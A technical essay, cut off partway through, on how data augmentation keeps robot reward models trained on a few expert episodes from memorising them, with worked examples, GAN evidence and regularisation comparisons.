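# Data augmentation for reward models trained on a few expert episodes: what it protects against and what it cannot fix

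## How a reward model memorises a small expert set

A reward model is a learned function that scores how good a state or a stretch of behaviour is for a task. In robotics, the input is usually a camera image, and a learning algorithm uses the score to decide which behaviour to strengthen. One way to build a reward model is to record an expert, often a person steering the robot with a hand controller, and train the model to give high scores to what the recordings contain. With only a few recordings, the model can fit them perfectly by memorising them, and its scores for everything else are then close to useless. The common defence is data augmentation, which makes random changes to the training inputs, such as crops, colour shifts and noise, without changing the labels.

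### Rewards, policies and episodes

In reinforcement learning, a *state* is the situation an agent faces at one moment, represented by joint angles, an image, or both. The agent takes an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. An *episode* is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and a *rollout* is an episode produced by running a particular policy. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards a little less than earlier ones. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the reward function defines what an agent should do, and the algorithm determines how.

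Somebody therefore has to supply the reward. This is easy in a simulator, where the program can check whether the cube is in the box, but not on a real robot. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes two usual options. People can label episodes by hand, which is slow, or engineers can tune hand-written reward functions through long trial and error, which gives brittle results. Demonstrations can avoid both, because people can usually stack blocks neatly even if they could never define "neatly stacked" in terms of pixels and joint angles.

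A reward model that memorises a small expert set generalises poorly. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) write that reward functions learned from demonstrations "rarely generalize to new scenarios". In their example, a reward function learned from someone packing a paintbrush may give arbitrary values to modelling clay, even though both are art supplies, which is what the person wanted packed.

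Much recent work tries to avoid memorisation through scale. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that use large pretrained models to judge many tasks with one shared evaluator. It also notes that work on the older approach, a separate reward for each task, continues. Memorisation of a small expert set is mostly a problem with that older approach, and much of the evidence comes from DeepMind's work with simulated robot arms in 2019 and 2020.

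### Three ways to train a policy

*Behaviour cloning* needs no reward. It fits a policy to the expert's recordings, with the state as input and the expert's action as the correct output. Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that its main weakness is that a small mistake takes the agent to a state the expert never visited, where the policy is less accurate, so the next mistake is likely to be larger.

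*Offline reinforcement learning* uses rewards but learns only from data collected once, beforehand, and the policy does not run in the environment until training is over. Since the agent cannot test unfamiliar actions, most methods are pessimistic about actions outside the data. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this pessimism the field's dominant design principle. If the stored data have no rewards, a reward model can supply them, but its mistakes then enter the training data and no later experience corrects them.

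*Adversarial imitation* alternates between training a reward model and training an agent. The reward model here is a *discriminator*, a classifier that separates expert data from the agent's own data. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes a loop that runs the current policy and stores what happens, updates the discriminator, and then updates the policy by reinforcement learning. A typical reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's probability that the data came from the expert, so the agent earns more when its behaviour is closer to the expert's. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016.

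Behaviour cloning is mainly a baseline here. The other two methods both depend on a model that separates expert data from other data, and they train it with much the same loss.

### The loss and its lowest point

Take two piles of recordings. The *expert set* holds episodes of the task done well. The *unlabelled data* are episodes of mixed and unknown quality, with no rewards attached. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, train a reward model on the two piles with the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for a two-way classifier:

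$$L(\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_E}\left[-\log R_\psi(s)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim D_U}\left[-\log\left(1-R_\psi(s')\right)\right]$$

Here $D_E$ is the expert set and $D_U$ is the unlabelled data. $R_\psi(s)$ is the model's score for state $s$, a number between 0 and 1, and $\psi$ is the model's adjustable parameters. Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over states drawn uniformly, with $s$ from $D_E$ and $s'$ from $D_U$. The logarithms are natural. The first term pushes the scores of expert states towards 1. An expert state has a loss of 0.01 if its score is 0.99, 0.69 if its score is 0.5, and 4.6 if its score is 0.01. The second term pushes the scores of unlabelled states towards 0.

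With unlimited data this is a sensible thing to minimise. Suppose a state turns up with frequency $p_E$ in expert behaviour and $p_U$ in the rest. Its contribution to the loss is $-p_E\log R-p_U\log(1-R)$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$R=\frac{p_E}{p_E+p_U}$$

A state that experts visit three times as often as non-experts scores 0.75, and a state that both visit equally often scores 0.5. An agent could learn from graded scores like these.

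This argument fails when the data are finite. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 numbers, and two recordings almost never contain exactly the same image. Each recorded state therefore appears in only one of the two sets, expert or unlabelled, and the formula returns either 1 or 0. Neither term of the loss can fall below zero, and the total is zero exactly when every recorded expert state scores 1 and every recorded unlabelled state scores 0. A network with a sigmoid output can get arbitrarily close to these scores but never reach them. Żołna and colleagues point out that a model can achieve this perfect result by memorising the expert states and giving 0 to all others.

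The loss covers only the expert and non-expert training images, so it doesn't constrain the model on other states. A lookup table that returns 1 for each expert image in the training set and 0 for any other image would minimise the loss. A model that measured progress on the task would have a higher loss, because the opening seconds of an expert episode look like those of any other episode, and the model would score them the same.

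A trained network won't necessarily become a lookup table, because many functions reach the same minimum and some of them generalise. But excess capacity and longer training seem to make memorisation more likely. In a toy problem in *Random Expert Distillation* (2019), a discriminator with more parameters than it needed gradually overfitted and gave arbitrary rewards in part of the state-action space. *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) reported that adding noise to the expert data helps, especially with few expert examples, and that without noise the discriminator can always separate expert from policy.

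### A worked example

Suppose the task is to lift a red cube. The tray also holds a blue cube, which is irrelevant to the task and doesn't move during an episode. The expert set has five episodes of 400 frames, and the red cube is in the air for the last 200 frames of each. The unlabelled data are 200 episodes of the same length, and for simplicity we assume they all fail. (Any successes among them would be false negatives, which are a separate problem.) In a tray 20 centimetres square, the chance that a randomly placed blue cube lands within a millimetre of one of the five expert positions is about 0.04%, so its position identifies the expert episodes almost perfectly.

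We can compare three reward models. The first gives every frame 0.5. The second uses only the red cube and gives 0.99 when the cube is in the air and 0.33 when it is not. Under the formula above, 0.33 is the best score for frames where the red cube is not in the air, because they make up half of the expert frames and all of the unlabelled ones. The third uses only the blue cube and gives 0.99 if the cube is at one of the five memorised positions and 0.01 otherwise.

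| Reward model | Training loss | Score of a sixth expert episode | Total reward, new success | Total reward, new failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everything | 1.39 | 0.5 throughout | 200 | 200 |
| Attends to the red cube | 0.96 | 0.33, then 0.99 | 265 | 133 |
| Attends to the blue cube | 0.02 | 0.01 throughout | 4 | 4 |

The memorising model has the lower training loss, by a factor of nearly fifty. But on a sixth expert episode, where the blue cube is in a new position, it outputs 0.01 for every frame, including those where the gripper is holding the red cube. The expert half of the loss is 4.6 on that episode, compared with 0.01 on the five training episodes.

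An agent that practises against this model earns 4 for a perfect lift and 4 for doing nothing, so it has no reason to prefer the lift. It could earn more only by pushing the blue cube to one of the five memorised positions. An offline agent does slightly better because its stored data contain five episodes with high rewards, which it can learn to imitate. Behaviour cloning would give roughly the same result without a reward model.

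The example is simplified, but similar memorisation has occurred in experiments. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used 100 human demonstrations to train a simulated arm to lift a red cube with two irrelevant blocks nearby. The discriminator reached perfect accuracy, which they attribute to its having memorised all 100 initial block positions. During training, the scores of these demonstrations approached 1, while those of 25 held-out demonstrations fell below 0.5, so the discriminator classed them as the agent's. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, found the same pattern on another lifting task with 50 expert episodes. Their discriminator kept classing the training demonstrations as successes, but did so for fewer and fewer of the held-out ones. Augmentation did not prevent this, since both groups were already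 distorting the training images. The irrelevant blocks are a spurious cue, a feature that separates expert episodes from the agent's but has nothing to do with the task, and ordinary distortion may leave such a cue intact.

The 2019 experiments also tested how well agents learn from a fully memorised reward. Żołna and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a fixed rule that gave a reward of 1 to every expert frame and 0 to every frame of the agent's own. On plain lifting, agents trained this way ended with about half the reward that the group's full method obtained. With the two irrelevant blocks in the scene, they averaged less than 5 out of a possible 200. So such a reward is sometimes useful. The agent's training data included the expert's recordings with their rewards of 1, and presumably an agent can learn to steer back towards similar states when the scene is simple enough. But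 because the rule gives 0 to everything the agent does, the agent cannot learn from it whether anything new it tries is an improvement.

### Two thousand frames, five examples

Five episodes of 400 frames make 2,000 training images, but for memorisation the number is closer to five, because much of what the images show changes only between episodes. Within each episode, the blue cube's position, the lighting, the camera angle, the scratches on the gripper and the operator's habits stay the same across all 400 frames.

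Statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in clusters. If N frames come in episodes of m frames each, the effective number of independent examples is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of a feature's variation that lies between episodes and not within them. For the blue cube $\rho$ is 1, and 2,000 frames count as 5. If a tenth of the variation lies between episodes, they count as about 49. For the height of the red cube, which goes from table to air in much the same way every time, $\rho$ is near 0 and the formula gives nearly the full 2,000. Even that is generous, since neighbouring frames are almost copies of each other. The same recordings can thus be ample for learning what a lift looks like and hopeless for learning that the blue cube does not matter.

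Training code tends to hide how few episodes there are. Santana calls whole trajectories the basic unit of data for imitation learning, but notes that they are commonly flattened into one long list of state-action pairs, and that treating the pairs as independent ignores the correlations within a trajectory. Shuffling the list mixes the episodes within each training batch, but neither shuffling nor a higher camera frame rate adds episodes.

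Testing on a random tenth of the frames, held back from training, misses this memorisation. The blue-cube model scores the held-back expert frames at 0.99 because they all come from episodes whose blue cube it saw in training. Only a test on a *held-out expert episode*, a whole episode kept out of training, reveals the problem.

### Scores that are too low and scores that are too high

Memorisation makes a reward model score good unseen states too low, so the agent gets the same poor reward whatever it does and learns little. Xu and Denil treat this error together with the opposite one, in which the model scores bad unseen states too high. The agent then learns readily, but it learns the wrong thing, because reinforcement learning searches for high scores and tends to find the states that the model scores too high.

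Xu and Denil's examples of the second mistake come from reward models fitted to states with known rewards, not from discriminators. A simulated walker collected high reward for holding a walking pose without moving. A robot arm dropped the object it was meant to lift but kept collecting reward because the gripper had left the camera's view. In a stacking task, the agent learned to block the camera's view of all the objects.

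Newer and much larger reward models make this mistake too. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used Robometer, a general-purpose robot reward model, to fine-tune a policy for opening the middle drawer of a cabinet. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but episodes in which the robot failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When the same policy was trained on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the noise. The paper's explanation is that most failures make little progress and score low, while opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores well above them, so training turns some of the low-scoring attempts into successes and others into wrong-drawer failures. Robometer did not learn from a handful of demonstrations, so this is not evidence about memorisation, but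 it does show that the second mistake can persist even with a great deal of training data.

Augmentation directly counters scores that are too low, because each distorted copy of an expert frame is another state that should score 1. It adds no examples of failures, such as a wrong drawer or a dropped object, that would teach the model to avoid scores that are too high. Testing on held-out expert episodes has the same limitation, since a model that gave every image a 1 would get a perfect result.

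## Choosing the distortions and applying them in training

Augmentation helps only if a distorted frame deserves the same score as the original. Let $R(s)$ be the correct score of state $s$ for the task, as opposed to the model's estimate $R_\psi(s)$. A distortion $g$ suits the task if

$$R(g(s))=R(s)$$

for every state $s$. Moving the whole picture of a lifted red cube two pixels to the left passes this test. Turning the cube blue fails it if the task is to lift the red one. Since the condition depends on the task, no distortion is safe in general.

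*Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus, 2020) states a similar condition for the value function $Q(s,a)$, the total reward an agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It calls a transformation $g$ optimality invariant if $Q(g(s),a)=Q(s,a)$. *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also assumes that the permitted distortions include the identity, which leaves the image unchanged and matters later, when the model has to score clean frames.

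Given a set $G$ of suitable distortions, the reward model's loss becomes an average over them:

$$L_{\text{aug}}(\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_E}\,\mathbb{E}_{g\sim G}\left[-\log R_\psi(g(s))\right]+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim D_U}\,\mathbb{E}_{g\sim G}\left[-\log\left(1-R_\psi(g(s'))\right)\right]$$

Training code approximates the inner averages by drawing a new $g$ each time it loads a frame, over many passes through the data. Kostrikov and colleagues further improved their value functions by averaging over two distorted copies at each update. If the input is a stack of consecutive frames, every frame in the stack should get the same distortion, because separate shifts would look like motion.

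### Eighty-one copies of one scene

The usual small shift comes from Kostrikov and colleagues, who pad each side of the image by 4 pixels, repeating the edge pixels, then crop a random window of the original size. The picture can move by up to 4 pixels in each direction, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 possible versions. They used 84 × 84 pixel images, but the count is the same at 64 × 64.

Suppose a model has memorized one expert frame exactly, so it scores the original at 0.99 and the 80 shifted copies at 0.01. The loss on that frame is 0.01 without augmentation and averages 4.55 with it. To bring the loss back down, the model must score all 81 versions near 1. Because $-\log$ is convex, uneven scores always give a higher average loss than equal scores with the same mean, so training pushes the versions of a frame towards one shared score.

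In the worked example, the 2,000 expert frames become 162,000 images, and a lookup table would need an entry for each. Learning to ignore the offset is probably easier for a convolutional network than learning such a table.

Random shifts can also make a spurious cue less useful than the real one. Suppose someone bumped the camera between recording sessions, so everything in the expert images is two pixels further left than in the unlabelled ones. Without augmentation, a model can use this offset to separate the two sets perfectly, and the loss can fall to zero. With random shifts of up to 4 pixels, each set covers nine horizontal offsets, seven of which occur in both sets. At those seven, a model that uses only the camera offset can do no better than a score of 0.5, so its loss can't go below 7/9 × 1.39 = 1.08. The model that attended to the red cube in the worked example had a loss of 0.96,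 so the red cube is now the better cue.

The size of the shift matters here. With shifts of up to 2 pixels the camera offset still gives a loss of 0.83 and beats the red cube. It takes shifts of 3 pixels, for a loss of 0.99, to reverse the order. A distortion has to be clearly larger than the accidental difference it is meant to hide. (Padding with repeated edge pixels has a small flaw for this purpose, since a network could in principle count the repeated columns and work out the original offset. Cropping from a slightly larger camera image avoids this.)

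A shift moves the tray, the gripper and both cubes together, so the blue cube is the same distance from the edge of the tray in all 81 copies. The 162,000 images still contain only five positions of the blue cube on the tray, and the model that memorised them still has a loss of 0.02. No frame of a sixth expert episode is a distorted copy of a training frame, so the augmented loss constrains the model's scores on that episode no more than the old loss did.

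Invariance may explain less of the benefit of shifts than this arithmetic suggests. Kostrikov and colleagues trained agents with image encoders of 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters on three control tasks. Without shifts, the larger encoders did worse, which points to overfitting. With shifts, all of them performed about equally well. But *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) points out that the cameras in these tasks are fixed relative to the agent, so tolerance of shifts has no obvious use. In its experiment on a running task, an agent trained without shifts failed to make consistent progress, while one trained with shifts for only the first 500,000 steps did slightly better than one trained with them throughout. The paper concludes that shifts mainly stabilize early learning. Both results concern value functions, whose training targets depend on their own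 earlier estimates. A reward model is trained on fixed labels, so instability may matter less and overfitting more.

### Matching the distortion to the cue

For their adversarial imitation experiments, Żołna and colleagues randomly changed brightness, contrast and saturation, cropped and rotated the images, and added Gaussian noise. When the robot had several cameras or other sensors, they also dropped some of the inputs at random, always keeping at least one. The table also includes two other common distortions: flips, and cutout, which blanks out a random square of the image.

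| Distortion | Cue it weakens | When it changes the correct score |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast | Lighting or exposure that differed between sessions | The task is to switch on a lamp or reach a state that an indicator light shows |
| Saturation, hue | White balance, faded or worn surfaces | Colour identifies the target |
| Shift, crop | Small differences in camera position | The crop removes the target or the landmark that identifies it |
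| Rotation | Camera tilt | Orientation counts, as with a cup that must stand upright |
| Horizontal flip | The side from which the operator tends to approach | The instruction says left or right, or the parts are not symmetrical |
| Gaussian noise | Sensor noise and faint pixel patterns | Success depends on a very small gap |
| Cutout | Any single patch, such as a scratch on the gripper | The square covers the target |
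| Dropping a camera | Quirks of one view | The remaining cameras can't see the outcome |

Flips and rotations call for the most caution because they come from object recognition, where an upside-down cat is still labeled a cat. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that in many reinforcement learning tasks these distortions would change the reward. *rQdia* (2025) gives the example of an agent rewarded for moving right, which a rotated image may show moving in a different direction.

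Colour shifts can do the same damage less visibly. A common setting multiplies saturation by a random factor from 0 to 2, and a factor of 0 turns the image grey. A model learning to tell a lifted red cube from a lifted blue one would then have to rely on any remaining difference in brightness, which random brightness changes would also obscure.

Cutout can also lead the reward model to reward the wrong behaviour. In the worked example, the best score for a frame with the red cube on the table is 0.33. If cutout hides the cube in randomly chosen frames from both sets, and nothing else in the image shows whether it is in the air, those frames are equally common in the two sets and their best score is 0.5. An agent that hid the cube from the camera for a whole episode would then earn 200, compared with 133 for leaving it in view on the table. Reinforcement learning can find this kind of behaviour: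 Xu and Denil's stacking agent learned to block the camera, although cutout was not the cause. Dropping cameras carries the same risk if the one that remains has a poor view.

The condition is hardest to meet when failures look almost like successes. In recent robot work, the reward is often the output of a small image classifier trained to detect whether the task is complete. *HACTS* (2025) trained one on about 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples, starting from a pretrained network. *PAKT* (2026) used about 1,500 positive frames and 3,000 negative ones, and deliberately collected near misses such as parts seated unevenly or, for a memory module, contact at the wrong slot. It credits these near misses with reducing false positives.

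Augmentation could undo some of that work. Memory slots on a circuit board look alike, and a tight crop can remove the surroundings that tell them apart. A flip reverses their order. If a 20-centimetre workspace fills an image 64 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 3 millimetres, and moderate noise can hide a module not fully seated. In each case the distortion makes a success and a near miss look the same, although they have opposite labels. Direct comparisons of distortions on classifiers like these seem scarce, so the choice rests mostly on this sort of reasoning and on evidence from neighbouring fields.

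*A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that distortions which strictly preserve the optimal behaviour make learning more efficient but may not be varied enough to help an agent generalise to new conditions. *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that small random shifts are among the best distortions for speeding up training, while blending in an unrelated image helps with generalisation. A reward model trained on five expert episodes needs augmentation mainly to help it generalise, so mild shifts alone are probably too cautious. It seems better to list the accidental differences between the expert and unlabelled recordings, and to use strong distortions on those and weak ones elsewhere.

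### Joint angles and short clips

Cropping works only on images, so a reward model that takes joint angles as input needs a different distortion. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) tested two on a simulated walking task. One multiplies the whole state by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2, and the other adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. Scaling improved the agent's performance, while noise reduced it. For an angle in radians, that noise has a standard deviation of 57 degrees, so a much smaller amount might have worked better. Scaling can also cause problems, because a factor of 1.2 turns a joint angle of 50 degrees into 60, which could be the difference between a closed gripper and an open one.

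Their main proposal, temporal cropping, works on time instead. It is meant for preference data, where a person watches two short clips of behaviour and says which is better. The reward model learns to predict the answer from the summed scores of the two clips, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$:

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0)=\frac{\exp\left(\sum_t R_\psi(s^1_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t R_\psi(s^0_t)\right)+\exp\left(\sum_t R_\psi(s^1_t)\right)}$$

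The original also gives the model the actions. Each clip is 60 steps long. The method picks a random length between 45 and 55 steps, cuts a stretch of that length from each clip in the comparison, and keeps the person's answer as the label. The two stretches can start at different points, so a single comparison gives 1,441 possible pairs, most of them nearly identical.

Both stretches must have the same length because the formula adds up scores over time. Suppose every frame of both clips scores 0.5, and one clip is cut to 55 frames and the other to 45. The sums are 27.5 and 22.5, so the formula predicts a 99.3% preference for the longer one, though the behaviour is equally good in both.

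The method also uses pseudo-labelling, in which the reward model labels extra pairs of clips itself and trains on those labels if it is confident enough, usually above 99%. In the headline result, an agent trained with 400 comparisons on a window-opening task matched one trained on the true reward, whereas PEBBLE, the underlying method, had needed about 2,500. That result used both augmentation and pseudo-labelling, so it shows little about how much augmentation contributes by itself.

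The ablation, in which Park and colleagues added each component to PEBBLE separately, is more useful. With 100 comparisons on the walking task, cropping and pseudo-labelling each improved on PEBBLE, and using both did best. The pattern was the same on window opening with 400 comparisons and on hammering with 10,000. Cropping helped at every strength they tried on the walking task, although the widest range of lengths did slightly worse than the next widest. Combining cropping with scaling or noise brought no further gain.

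So temporal cropping helps on its own, at least in simulation. But the answers in these experiments came from a program that compared the true rewards of the two clips. The method assumes that a human would give the same answer about slightly shorter clips, and experiments with a program can't test that. This assumption is most plausible for walking, where one stretch looks much like the next. If a robot drops the cube in the last five steps of a clip, cropping out those steps may remove the reason for the answer.

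Temporal cropping applies to models that score a stretch of behaviour. It does not help a model that scores single frames, because a cropped episode contains only frames the model already has. Reversing a clip usually changes the correct score, so it is a way to produce examples of failure rather than a form of augmentation.

### Distorting both sets

Expert frames are in short supply, but distorting only those frames creates a new cue. If expert frames have noise and unlabelled frames don't, the model can identify the expert frames perfectly from the noise, without using the cube. It will later give every clean frame a low score, including those from good episodes. Żołna and colleagues avoided this in their offline work by augmenting all inputs to the reward model.

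The best measurements of this effect come from generative adversarial networks (GANs), the image generators that inspired adversarial imitation. In a GAN, a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs. With little data, the discriminator memorises the photographs it is trained on. In *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a discriminator on 10% or 20% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Its accuracy rose to nearly 100% on the training photographs and fell below 30% on photographs it had not seen. Robot experiments show a similar gap between training and held-out demonstrations.

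They then compared places to apply the distortions, this time with the full set of photographs. They measured the results with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better.

| Images distorted | FID, shifts only | FID, shifts, cutout and colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.59 | 9.59 |
| Real images only | 19.16 | 49.38 |
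| Real and generated, but only when training the discriminator | 100.13 | 126.96 |
| Real and generated, when training both networks | 9.04 | 8.59 |

When only the real images were distorted, the generator learned to copy the distortions, a problem called *leaking*, and produced pictures with unnatural colours and square holes. *Image Augmentations for GAN Training* (2020) likewise found that distorting both real and generated images, with the generator also learning from the distorted versions, helped substantially, since the discriminator could no longer use the artefacts to tell real images from generated ones.

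In the third row, both kinds of image had the same distortions, yet the result was worse than with one-sided augmentation. The discriminator classified distorted images with more than 90% accuracy but recognised fewer than 10% of the generator's clean images as fakes. The generator learned from those clean images, so it received no useful signal.

A reward model is often in the same position, because it trains on distorted frames and then scores clean ones. I expect a much smaller drop if its frames are fixed in advance, as in offline reinforcement learning, because no opponent adapts to its errors while it trains. In adversarial imitation, the agent does adapt. One simple precaution is to leave some training frames undistorted. Another is to have the model score several distorted copies of each new frame and average the results. Zhao and colleagues needed differentiable distortions because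 the generator learns from gradients that pass through them. Reinforcement learning uses only the reward model's final score, so the distortions don't have to be differentiable.

### How far the comparison with image generators holds

Leaking is less of a problem for robots. A GAN's generator sets every pixel and can draw square holes if they raise its score, but a robot arm can't add noise to its own camera images or change their colour balance. It can cover the lens, which is one more reason for caution with cutout. Some methods are therefore more attractive for robots than for GANs. *Consistency regularisation*, for instance, penalises the discriminator for scoring two distorted versions of an image differently. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, explains that this can let distortions leak into the generated images, because the discriminator no longer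 marks them down. The same tolerance is useful in a robot's reward model, whose scores shouldn't drop because the camera has shifted.

Robots are at a disadvantage compared with generators because they control less of what the discriminator receives. Żołna and colleagues point out that a generator fully controls this input, so it can eventually match even an irrelevant feature of the real data. A robot can't change the overall brightness or where the blue cube started, so if the discriminator relies on such a feature, nothing the robot does will improve its reward.

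The amounts of data are also hard to compare. Zhao and colleagues produced convincing faces from 100 portraits, but those are 100 separate pictures, while five episodes contain only five arrangements of the tray. FID also measures the generator's output, not whether the discriminator would rank an unfamiliar success above an unfamiliar failure, as a reward model must. I take the GAN results as good evidence that both sets need the same distortions, and as weaker evidence about how much augmentation will improve a reward.

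### How strong the distortions should be

Karras, Aittala and colleagues studied augmentation strength in more detail in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020). Their pipeline applies each of 18 transformations with probability $p$. Even a small $p$ leaves few images clean. About 15% are unaltered at $p=0.1$, and fewer than 2% at $p=0.2$.

The best strength depended heavily on the amount of data. With 2,000 training images, strong augmentation worked best, and most of the benefit came from flips, quarter turns, shifts and other geometric changes. Colour changes helped modestly, while filtering, noise and cutout did little. With 10,000 images, high values of $p$ helped less, and with 140,000, every kind of augmentation hurt. A reward model trained on a few episodes has little data, which favours strong distortion. The ranking of distortions may not carry over,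 though, because faces in a photograph collection vary in pose and position, whereas recordings from a fixed robot camera may differ mainly in lighting.

Karras and colleagues also showed that a distortion that would destroy information if applied to every image can be used safely if it is skipped some of the time. If every image gets a random quarter turn, with all four orientations equally likely, the generator can't learn which orientation is correct. If some images skip the turn, upright faces are more common than faces in any other orientation, and the generator can learn that upright is correct. In practice it did so reliably while $p$, the probability of applying the distortion, stayed below about 0.85, and they suggest 0.8 as a safe limit.

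That limit is too high for a reward model. If the expert leaves a cup upright and failed attempts leave it upside down, then at $p=0.8$ an expert image appears upright 40% of the time and a failure image 20% of the time. The formula for the best score then gives 0.67 for an upright cup and 0.33 for an upside-down one.

| Probability of a random quarter turn | Best score, upright cup | Best score, inverted cup |
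|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The order holds as long as $p$ is below 1, but the gap shrinks as $p$ rises, and the reward model's other errors can more easily exceed a small gap. Skipping therefore reduces the harm from an unsuitable distortion but does not eliminate it.

To avoid a search over fixed values, Karras and colleagues adjust $p$ during training. They start at zero and raise or lower it every four batches, depending on a measure of overfitting. One of their two measures is

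$$r_v=\frac{a-b}{a-c}$$

where $a$ is the discriminator's average output on training images, $b$ its average on real images kept out of training, and $c$ its average on generated images. The result is 0 if unseen real images score like training images and 1 if they score like generated ones. The other measure, $r_t$, needs no extra data. It is the average sign of the discriminator's output on the training images, which rises as the discriminator grows more certain that they are real, and the target is 0.6. Both measures led to better results than the best fixed $p$, which tended to be too strong early in training and too weak later.

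Only $r_v$ carries over well to reward models. A GAN discriminator should become less certain as the generator improves, so high confidence is a warning sign. But a reward model that compares expert episodes with failures should be confident, so $r_t$ would wrongly penalise it. For reward models, held-out expert episodes replace the validation images in $r_v$, and unlabelled episodes replace the generated images. In the worked example, $r_v$ is 0 for the model that attends to the red cube and 1 for the model that memorised the blue cube. Computing $r_v$ requires holding out at least one expert episode, which is a fifth of the expert set when there are only five.

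An automatic controller could still raise $p$ too far here. No amount of shifting, rotation or noise short of hiding the blue cube will stop the model from using its position, so $r_v$ would stay near 1 and the controller would keep raising $p$. Eventually the distortions could obscure the red cube as well. In a similar case, Karras and colleagues used 2,000 images, and $p$ climbed past the safe limit. Image quality began to fall once $p$ passed about 0.5. A cap on $p$ is sensible. If $r_v$ remains high at the cap, the model is probably using a cue that these distortions don't affect.

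Fixed settings may be good enough. Zhao and colleagues used shifts of up to an eighth of the image width, a cutout square half as wide as the image, brightness changes of up to 0.5 either way, contrast factors from 0.5 to 1.5, and saturation factors from 0 to 2. With 1,000 photographs of faces, these settings reduced the FID from 62 to 26, compared with 21 for the adaptive method. With 1,000 photographs of cats, they did slightly better than the adaptive method, at 42 against 43. The same settings are reasonable starting values for a reward model, except for cutout and saturation, which need the checks described above.

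### Dropout, weight decay and gradient penalties

Augmentation is one of several ways to keep a discriminator from overfitting. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* compared many of the others by training more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks, using 11 demonstrations per task and keeping only every twentieth step of each demonstration. The inputs were joint positions and similar measurements, not images.

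*Dropout* sets randomly chosen inputs or internal units to zero at each training step. *Weight decay* pulls the network's weights towards zero. A *gradient penalty* discourages outputs that change too sharply when the input changes a little, and *spectral normalisation* limits how much each layer can stretch its input. The study also tried *mixup*, which trains on blends of two examples; a bonus for uncertain outputs; and PUGAIL, a loss that allows for successes among the agent's own data.

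Spectral normalisation performed best overall. Gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay performed similarly to one another and only slightly worse, which surprised the researchers, who had not seen dropout or weight decay used in adversarial imitation before. Agents did very well on the four easiest tasks without explicit regularisation. Explicit regularisation mattered more on harder tasks, such as controlling a humanoid, and when the demonstrations came from humans rather than a trained agent. PUGAIL outperformed spectral normalisation on the two tasks with human demonstrations.

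Dropout and weight decay worked best at strong settings. The best dropout rates were 50% for inputs and 75% for hidden units, and the best weight decay coefficient was 10, far above the usual values in supervised learning. Removing half the inputs is a kind of augmentation, similar to dropping cameras, and models that read joint angles can use it in addition to scaling and noise. A very low learning rate also acted as a regulariser. Without regularisation inside the network, the best rate for the discriminator was one millionth, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the agent. Discriminators with a single hidden layer did best on all tasks, and narrower layers also helped with human demonstrations.

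The study is large enough that these comparisons should be taken seriously, but they don't show whether dropout or weight decay can replace augmentation. The study did not test image distortions, and it measured the agent's average performance over all of training, not the discriminator's scores on held-out demonstrations. The GAN evidence suggests that augmentation and other regularisers complement each other. Zhao and colleagues' discriminator already had spectral normalisation but still memorised its training images until they added augmentation.

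General-purpose regularisation penalties can even make a reward model more likely to rely on a spurious cue. They favour simple solutions, and Żołna and colleagues argue that an irrelevant feature is often easier to use than a relevant one. For example, a blue cube that stays still for 400 frames may well be easier to learn than the difference between a firm grasp and a near miss. When Żołna and colleagues added spectral normalisation to their discriminator, it did slightly better but still failed once there were irrelevant blocks in the scene.

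## Labelling stored robot data from a few demonstrations

A robotics laboratory may hold thousands of recorded episodes with no rewards attached, many of them failures. Recording a few good demonstrations of a new task takes little effort by comparison. Offline Reinforced Imitation Learning (ORIL), which Żołna and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses the demonstrations to assign a reward to every stored frame, then trains a policy on the labelled data. The loss in the worked example and the warning that a model can minimise it by memorising both come from the ORIL paper. The paper also proposes augmentation as the remedy, so its experiments are the obvious place to look for evidence that augmentation works on stored data.

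### The algorithm

ORIL first splits the unlabelled episodes into two halves, A and B. Each training update then has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of expert frames and a batch of unlabelled frames from half A, and distort the images in both.
2. Update the reward model on the distorted frames.
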